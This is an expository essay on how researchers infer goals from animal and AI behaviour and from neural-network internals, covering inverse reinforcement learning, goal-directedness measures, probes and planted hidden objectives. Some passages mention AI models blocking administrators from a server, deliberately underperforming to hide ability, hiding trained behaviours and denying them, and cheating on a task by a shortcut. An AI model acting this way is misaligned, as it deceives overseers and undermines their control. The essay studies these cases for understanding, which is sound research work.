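Some differences between attributions would never show up in behaviour. If we double every value we assign to a rat's outcomes, we predict the same choices. Neither set of numbers is more correct than the other, and the same is true of the fifteen groupings of Hull's equation.

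Dennett thought that two people could attribute quite different beliefs and desires to someone, each predicting well but making different mistakes, and that there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right. We could then choose the attribution whose mistakes mattered less to us. This is plausible if nothing inside the person corresponds to either attribution. But suppose researchers found a brain state that one attribution describes as the desire for food, and that changing this state changed only the actions which that attribution explains by the desire. They would then have a reason to prefer that attribution, regardless of which had predicted the person's behaviour better.

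## Inferring a machine's goal from its behaviour

Researchers in artificial intelligence often represent a goal by a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a system supposedly prefers. Saying that a machine has a goal then means that it acts to get the highest number it can. This claim has no empirical content until someone specifies the utility function, even though it looks more exact than what Tolman and Hull wrote about rats.

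### Every behaviour maximises something

The proof takes two lines:

1. Let u be 1 whenever the machine does what it in fact does in a given situation, and 0 whenever it does anything else.
2. Nothing can score more than 1 at any step, and the machine scores 1 at every step, so it maximises u.

If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, no behaviour can score higher than any other. A robot vacuum cleaner that spends all day bumping into the same chair leg maximises this function, and so does a brick. Saying that the robot maximises some utility function therefore rules out nothing. The more specific claim that it maximises the amount of dirt it collects rules out behaviour we could observe, such as driving around a pile of crumbs.

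The function u is also useless for prediction. If we construct it from what the robot did on Monday, we have to see what the robot does on Tuesday before we can extend u to cover Tuesday's behaviour.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In reinforcement learning, programmers train a program by giving it a number, called a reward, after each step and adjusting it to collect more reward in total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a system seems to be pursuing from what the system does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all rewards for which a given behaviour is the best possible, and found that this set is typically large.

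Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner always drives to the right-hand end of a corridor, where its charger is, and stops there. It may get a reward for charging, for touching the right-hand wall or for being far from where it started. Any of these rewards would explain its behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats other behaviours by the widest margin. This rule selects a single reward from several that fit the behaviour equally well, but it provides no evidence that the selected reward is the true one.

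Some of the ambiguity about a machine's goal is harmless because it doesn't affect the behaviour we predict, just as doubling all the values we assign to a rat's outcomes doesn't change the choices we expect it to make. We can often remove the rest by changing the machine's surroundings. For example, if a robot drives down a corridor to a charger by the wall, its goal could be to reach the charger or the wall. If we move the charger to the middle of the corridor and the robot goes there instead, its goal was not to reach the wall.

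Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied systems that choose somewhat randomly but choose better actions more often. Even perfect knowledge of such a system's behaviour in one environment does not determine its reward. One reason is that moving reward from one step to another can leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose a robot multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step it has to wait. It then values a reward of 1 on the next step the same as a reward of 0.9 now, so we cannot infer from its choices which it gets. If we could make it less patient, so that it multiplied by 0.5 instead, the later reward would be worth 0.5 to it, while the immediate one would still be worth 0.9. The paper shows that observing a system at two levels of patience, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward apart from an added constant.

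This is encouraging, but it depends on knowing how the system turns rewards into choices.

### When the agent may be irrational

Ann pays for a gym and hardly ever goes. Her friends say that she wants to be fit but puts things off. They are attributing two things to her: a want, and a faulty way of acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call these the reward function, R, and the planner, p. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation. If π is Ann's policy, an explanation of her behaviour is any pair for which

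p(R) = π

Many pairs satisfy this equation, including some absurd ones:

| What Ann wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To be fit | She puts things off |
| Nothing at all | She would follow policy π whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She always does what she wants |
| To avoid everything she does | She always does what she least wants |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so changing Ann's surroundings does not help to distinguish them, although it did help with the vacuum cleaner. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner.

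The last three explanations seem contrived, but a preference for simplicity gives us little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for Ann's policy is a million bits long. We can recover the policy from any pair by applying the planner to the reward, which might take another 100 bits. So every pair needs a program of at least 999,900 bits, because otherwise adding those 100 bits would give a program for her policy shorter than a million bits. We can construct each of the absurd pairs from the policy with a short instruction, such as "let the reward be 1 for doing what π does". If that takes 100 bits, the absurd pairs need at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the minimum.

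The sensible explanation can't be much simpler than this, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also turns any explanation into one of almost equal length in which Ann wants the opposite. Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could make the sensible explanation very short, but only by designing a language with the answer built in.

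They conclude that anyone who infers wants from behaviour has to assume something about wants or rationality that cannot be learned from the behaviour. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree when somebody is being irrational.

Particular claims about goals can still be tested despite this result, which assumes that the observer already knows what Ann would do in every situation and so has nothing left to predict. In practice we know only part of a system's policy. If we assume that the system is fairly competent, "it wants to charge" and "it wants to touch the wall" lead to different predictions about what it will do when we move the charger, and one of them can turn out false. But a claim about a goal has this empirical content only in combination with an assumption about competence, just as Heyes and Dickinson assumed that a rat with a belief and a desire combines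 them rationally. The result is more serious when a system behaves oddly, because we then have to decide whether it has an odd goal or pursues an ordinary one badly.

### Comparing agents with devices

We can give empirical content to the claim that a machine has a goal by comparing it with another explanation of the machine's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's intentional stance. It compares describing a system as an agent, which tries to achieve something, with describing it as a device, which just responds to its inputs by a fixed rule.

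In the experiments, a yellow triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of error at each step. The device descriptions, which also allowed for error, were tables that gave an action for each combination of the triangle's last move and what was now in front of it. With six kinds of thing in front, four possible last moves and four possible actions, there are 4²⁴ such tables, or nearly 300 trillion.

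Let G be the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D their probability averaged over all the device descriptions. If we begin by thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, then

probability that it is an agent = G ÷ (G + D)

This average is what prevents the device descriptions from winning automatically. Some table in the collection may fit the moves very well, but it has to share its credit with all the tables that don't. Orseau and colleagues' figures for six paths imply the following:

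| What the triangle did | Better explanation | How many times as probable it made the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | Device | More than 200 million |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent | About 700 trillion |
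| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The slow route to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and the triangle made many more moves. For the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues had to let agents switch goals occasionally, because otherwise the device explanation would have been judged more probable.

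These verdicts could have come out differently, so the claim that the triangle is an agent has content here. That content comes from limiting the possible goals to four beforehand. If "run in circles" had been one of them, the circling triangle might have counted as an agent. Orseau and colleagues also consider counting every possible program as a device, with shorter programs given more weight. But then one of the devices is a program that works out how to reach the magenta balloon and goes there, so describing the agent as a device would never take more than a fixed number of extra bits, however long we watched.

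*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out another weakness of the method, which is that it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop anything.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock in a pipe fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

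Their example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It tries to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should try to go right. Now suppose that the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. The chances swap, and the mouse should try to go left in order to slide right. A mouse with a fixed tendency to head right would not change. Hershberger's chicks, with their retreating food bowl, failed a test of this kind.

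By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs produced by reinforcement learning. Once trained, the program does not adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different program if the change had been present during training.

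However, as with Taylor's law of goals, the mouse has to know what its situation requires before we can expect it to adapt. Kenton and colleagues address this by repeating the situation until the mouse has had time to learn. That works for an animal, but not for a program that has stopped learning. Some of these programs can still read a description of the new situation and choose differently, so whether they pass the test may depend on whether anyone gives them that description.

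### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives different answers for the same mouse, depending on which variables the researcher has labelled as describing how the world works. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and they wanted a numerical measure of goal-directedness. They too started from the intentional stance.

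To measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, they need to know what behaviour the goal predicts. An agent with a goal may be more or less competent, so they consider every level of competence. At each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves that level of success, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal. For a single decision in situation s, this gives action a the probability

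p(a) = exp(β × U(a, s)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × U) over all the available actions)

where U(a, s) is the utility the agent can expect from the action, and β is its competence. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β increases, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The measure is then

goal-directedness = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log p(a) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system really does. With more than one decision, we add up the terms for each. In words, the measure is how much better we predict the system by assuming the goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits.

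Suppose a mouse is at a fork where cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses it. There are two actions, so random guessing gives each a probability of 1/2, and log₂(1/2) = −1.

A mouse that always takes the path to the cheese fits an extremely high β, which gives that path a probability of 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, its score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. For a mouse that takes the cheese path 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, which requires β = 0.69. The average logarithm is

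0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72

so the mouse scores −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, because no value of β predicts it better than guessing.

We can read these scores as amounts of evidence. At 0.28 bits per choice, ten choices provide about 2.8 bits on average, so they are typically about seven times as probable if the mouse is after the cheese, with that degree of competence, as if it chooses at random. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28, since a negative β predicts its choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding the cheese that often is no more likely to be an accident than seeking it, and they note that anyone who dislikes this result can add a minus sign.

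The measure avoids the triviality problem by restricting what utility can depend on. Consider a mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half of the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. If utility could depend on the turn itself, the mouse would score a full bit for the goal of turning left, and any creature that never varied its behaviour would get the highest possible score for some goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise measuring goal-directedness towards things other than the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think it would reveal little to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. (A language model is a program that predicts and produces text.)

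If we do not know the goal, we can try a class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it, and widened the goal in steps. When the goal was a single square, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 for the true goal (using natural logarithms). When the goal was three squares long, the score fell to 16.8, because more ways of behaving now did well, which made doing well weaker evidence of trying. The highest score the program found for any goal hardly changed, from 34.3 to 33.6, because in both cases the agent went to the nearest part of the goal and so looked as if it was aiming at that part alone.

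A high score does not show what causes the behaviour. A mouse that runs towards cheese purely from habit would also score 1 bit, and we would have to devalue the cheese to find out whether habit was the cause. The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. MacDermott and colleagues admit that two almost identical systems can have very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places.

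### Missing cheese, black holes and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard use variations on the mouse to argue against such measures. They consider some of their objections technical and easy to fix, and I agree about those.

In one variation, there is no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as possible and seems to be pursuing cheese perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that room, so every behaviour is still as goal-directed as it can be. But the score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, not a percentage of the maximum, so this does not matter. A room without cheese gives us no evidence about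 whether a mouse wants cheese, so 0 is the right score, and we would need a room with cheese to find out. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean the goal is absent.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the verdict depends on how we set up the model, because we could represent falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes. But if both outcomes have the same utility, every behaviour yields the same amount, and the score is still 0. The score can be higher only for a different goal, such as falling in from the left, which a mouse could really have.

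Their example with two mice is harder. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does, and they may be competing. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The sensible action for each mouse depends on what the other is likely to do, which in turn depends on what the other expects of it. MacDermott and colleagues' model has only one agent, in an environment that does not reason about it. They could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and measure the first mouse's score as before, but this works only if the second mouse's way of behaving would not change in response to a change in the first's. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

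This is a serious practical limitation, since AI systems increasingly deal with people and with one another. But there may still be a fact about what the mice want. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that being unable to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. The question about the bluff is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a clever mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse with a bad nose can make the same move.

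I think the most fundamental objection, which also applied to the rats, is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. If all the cheese in our experiments is cheddar, a mouse will have exactly the same score for the goal of getting cheese and the goal of getting cheddar. We could separate these goals by putting cheddar on one side and cream cheese on the other, but we could then ask about the brand. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with legal ownership of it. Their more practical example is a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its server. It could be trying to prevent changes to its internal settings, or to keep people out for some other reason, and these goals would lead to different behaviour once administrators found another way in.

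A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes this problem worse. Suppose a mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only by pulling a lever, so that once we know the lever's position, the mouse's choice gives us no further information about the cheese. The theorem implies that the mouse must score at least as high for the goal of moving the lever as for the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this result as an advantage, because we can find evidence of a system's goal for next week by looking at what it tries to bring about tomorrow. But it also means that a high score alone cannot show whether a goal is final or only a means to another goal.

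They can answer that experiments can test each of these differences, as experiments on the rats tested the difference between sweetness and calories. No finite set of experiments will exclude every finer description, but that is true of any scientific claim. However, they cannot offer a score that is independent of the outcomes the researcher chose to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score describes the fit between a system and a model of it, and not an objective property of the system. The score does describe that fit, but it does not follow that it isn't an objective property of the system. Once a researcher has chosen the outcomes and the situations, the score depends on what the mouse does, and it may not be the score the researcher hoped for.

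### Ability and willingness in language models

A mouse that reaches the cheese only 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may care a great deal and have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it 0.28 bits in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given:

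goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Given its skill at measuring, the model should manage 17 cm, but it manages 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice, out of the 2 cm its skill allows, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A less skilled model can score 1 without building the best tower, as long as it does as well as its skill allows.

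The difficult part is finding out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones and tested the model on those separately. One task used blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For a 9 cm block that is 0.9 cm, and averaging four measurements would halve it. The researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. This gave them the result to expect from a model that measured as carefully as it could.

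They used four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** also build the two towers, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia after each step.
- **Combined:** do all this without knowing the heights.

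The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to measure the blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times as part of a larger task than when finding the height was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. In a run of the two-block task, the same model measured the two tallest blocks four times each and built the best possible tower.

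A model's goal-directedness score could differ from its success at a task. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which towers to build, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. These measures could have disagreed, and their agreement is the kind of evidence Miller wanted for thirst.

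The shortfall could have other explanations. Long conversations can make language models less accurate. To check this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the full task. A model might also lack the ability to see how the parts of a task fit together. The researchers read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some had needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

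I am less sure that "willingness" is the right word for what remains. If a model is holding back, encouragement should help. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed. It may have learned in training to keep its work short, which Everitt and colleagues recognise as a competing goal. It may also have an inability that appears only when it has several things to do.

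The measure also relies on models doing their best on the smaller tasks. A model that was equally careless on the smaller and larger tasks would get a perfect score, and so would one that deliberately did badly on the smaller tasks to hide what it could do. The formula also doesn't settle the odd cases, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might. For the stone and the mouse beside the black hole, the best result and the random result are the same, so the formula requires dividing zero by zero.

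### A useless key

In 2026, researchers still had no agreed method for inferring a machine's goal from its behaviour. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that the word "agent" lacked a standard definition, and they treated goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions for comparing systems. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested were by then well behind the best available, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The test method matters more than the scores, and so does the question of whether behaviour is enough to identify a goal.

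Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in much more detail. They gave it a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square, one step at a time. They then reflected the maze, rotated it, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the task equally difficult, so a model that is heading for the goal should do equally well on every version, whereas a model that merely tends to go up and to the right should do worse on some. They found no significant differences in performance between the versions.

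Some of the mazes also contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. Other mazes had the key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key on 17% of its attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the model collected it 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

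"It wants to reach the goal square" therefore predicts most, but not all, of what this model does. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys are worth having, and that the instructions do not always override this. We could describe the result as a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or as a habit that the word "key" sets off. These descriptions predict different behaviour if the instructions say that picking up a key ends the game in failure. A model that collects keys because it expects them to be useful should then stop, while a habit might persist.

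Failures are harder to interpret. The model chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes, but only 78.7% of the time in the largest. A wrong turn could mean that the model was no longer aiming for the goal, could not work out the route, or had misread the map and was taking a route that made sense given that misreading. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Alexis Bellot and others in 2025 that a gap between a system's picture of the world and the world itself strictly limits what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Experimenters could at least let a rat taste the food again before they tested it. To tell whether a language model has misread the map or lacks the goal, researchers need evidence of where the model takes the goal square to be, and that evidence has to come from something other than the moves they are trying to explain.

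## Looking for goals inside neural networks

Researchers can look for this evidence inside the model. A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Training sets the network's weights, which determine how strongly each unit affects the next. The numbers the units produce, called the network's activity, change with every input. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of this activity or overwrite any part of it.

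A goal is more than a summary of what the network does only if some internal state represents an outcome and steers the network towards it. The destination stored in a car's satnav is a simple example. If we replace the stored address, the satnav gives directions to the new one from wherever the car is. If the satnav also copied every address into a log, we could read today's destination there too, but editing the log would not change the directions.

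A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, as it is in the satnav's log. To show that the network uses the information, researchers must change the activity and check whether the behaviour changes to match. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about one.

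### Reading a map and failing to change it

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the activity of their maze-walking model, recorded just before it began to reason about a move. Each probe took the coordinates of a square and predicted whether the square held a wall, open space, the model or the goal. The better probe was correct about 70% of the time. It identified between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, depending on the size of the maze, but also labelled some neighbouring squares as the goal. When it was restricted to a single square, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal, even in the largest mazes.

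This helps to explain the model's wrong turns. The researchers worked out the best moves on the map the probe had decoded and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were sensible on the decoded map, so the model may have been heading for the goal with an imprecise idea of where it was.

However, some of these matches would occur by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than they fitted the decoded map (87% against 82.5%, averaged over the maze sizes). Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for the goal discards the uncertainty about its location. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real maze did. But more candidates also make it easier for any move to count as sensible.

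The researchers then tried to change the model's internal map. They took activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was in a different position and copied it into the model while it worked on the original maze. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the map or immediately before the answer.

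Replacing everything the model computes from the map's text is close to showing it a different map, so this does not locate a state that stands for the goal. The places the probes read may be like the satnav's log. The model may also store several copies of the information, in which case changing one would not be enough.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make it unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game.

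The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The prediction could also be "never". Both predictions depend on what the network is going to do. Each probe read just 32 numbers, from the position in the network that corresponded to the square, and had 160 adjustable weights, so it was too simple to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that read the board instead of the network's activity did much worse.

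When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed.

To find out whether the network used these plans, they made 400 puzzles with a short route and a long one. In half of the puzzles these were routes for the player, and in the other half they were routes for a box. Left alone, the network took the short route. For each possible answer k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ, which it uses to measure how strongly the activity g points to that answer. The researchers added these weights to the activity:

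new g = g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

| What the researchers tried to change | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with untrained probes |
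|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The player's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The player's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes sometimes worked too, presumably because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the network from it. The evidence is therefore the difference between the two columns, which is large except for boxes in the first layer. "The network plans to push this box to the left" is a claim about an internal state, and the test supported it but could have contradicted it.

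The interventions changed the network's plan but not its goal, since it still pushed the boxes onto the targets. To find the goal, researchers would need a state they could change so that the network pushed boxes toward different squares, such as the corners, and found new routes when walls were in the way.

A network may have a goal without having an internal state that represents it. A satnav that always gave directions to the nearest hospital would not need to store a destination, because the destination would be built into the way it searched for routes. The Sokoban network extends parts of its plans backwards from the targets, so its goal may also be built in. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly conclude from the mouse neurons that track progress between rewards that an animal may reach its goals without explicitly representing them.

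### Whether goals have a common signature

Bush and colleagues knew what to look for because they knew the rules of Sokoban. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a classifier that could recognise goal-directedness whatever the goal was. They compared two ways of producing a policy. One is to choose rewards at random and find the best policy for them, and the other is to choose the actions at random. A policy counts as goal-directed if it is more likely to come from random rewards:

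G = P(policy, given random rewards) ÷ P(policy, given random actions)

It is impossible to work through every possible reward, so the researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies that came from rewards and policies that did not. If the classifier gives a probability c that a policy came from rewards, then G = c ÷ (1 − c). A policy with c = 0.8, for example, has G = 4.

They considered a policy even more goal-directed if it suited *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because an agent has to look far ahead to find them. They applied this idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, which they trained further on maths problems. One version received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) in each solution, and another on a single token chosen at random. Using the models' activity, a classifier could distinguish the versions. On models trained on a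 different set of maths problems, it correctly ranked feedback on one token as the sparsest, followed by feedback on ten tokens and then feedback on every token.

The classifier had therefore detected something about how the models were trained, though it is much less clear that this was goal-directedness. A model that gets feedback on one random token has less to learn from than a model that gets feedback on all of them, but it does not have to look further ahead.

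In another experiment, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on policies for driving a simulated taxi. They then changed 70 to 80 of the actions in policies that had learned to deliver passengers, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The changed policies should have looked less goal-directed, but the classifiers rated them about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary.

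Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have any common signature. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups separable by a straight boundary. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Given enough networks for a fair test, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not encode goals directly, because very different weights can produce the same goal, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisation.

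Different weights can do the same thing, as in a chain of two units that each multiply their input by a weight. If the weights are 2 and 3, the chain multiplies its input by 6. So does a chain with weights of 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. A classifier given only lists of such weights may find no pattern. But if we put 1 into each chain and record the activity at the end, we get 6 every time.

Similarly, anyone could find out which task one of the 1,000 networks had learned by giving it points from both tasks and checking which task's points it sorted correctly, unless the same boundary worked for both. The weights therefore contained the information, but the classifiers failed to extract it. We can infer little from this failure about Xu and Rivera's language models, because their classifier used the models' activity rather than their weights, and all the models began as copies of the same network,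 so their units corresponded. A network that sorts points also doesn't act to achieve anything, so it has a goal only in a very weak sense.

Multiple realisation is a strong objection to a universal goal detector, but a weak one to searching each network separately, as Bush and colleagues did. Mice and octopuses may have different cells for hunger, but an experimenter could still find and stimulate the cells in each. Multiple realisation does make MacCorquodale and Meehl's requirement that a construct fit the next lower level of science less useful. Researchers know every weight in a network, but if many arrangements of weights could produce the same goal, the requirement rules out very few proposed goals.

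### Objectives that researchers planted

Researchers who look for goals in an ordinary language model have no known answer to check their findings against. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues provided one by training a hidden objective into a language model. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to discover it.

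*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes the result as a success. The teams identified the objective with the help of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that people can often interpret. Because the correct answer was known, the teams' answers could have been shown to be wrong, unlike a bare assertion about an ordinary model's goals. But the teams also used other techniques, so their success does not show that they needed to look inside the model.

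*AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt that examining a model's internals reveals its goals better than testing its behaviour does. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. With a tool that generated many varied texts for the model to continue, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped in some cases, but less than the best tools that relied on behaviour alone.

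Szablewski and colleagues suspected that planted behaviours might still be unrealistically easy to find by examining a model's internals. They gave each small language model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained other models to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk.

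They then tried to detect the quirks from activity recorded while the models dealt with unrelated topics. One of their tools was a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Using it, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had been through one of the seven methods, but only 16.3% in the imitators. An investigator using the same tool can therefore find a quirk in one model and miss it in another that behaves similarly.

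We would expect this if networks can realise the same preference in different ways, but Szablewski and colleagues suggest that some models were easy to read partly because their training text was written in an unnatural style. If so, the tool may have picked up traces of that text rather than whatever made the model recommend Italian food. Researchers could test this by removing the activity that the tool responds to and checking whether the preference disappears too.

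Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, intervened on something like a motive. They found patterns of activity that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The pattern for desperation grew stronger just before the model cheated on a task by taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut no more than about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed this pattern, and about 70% of the time when they amplified it.

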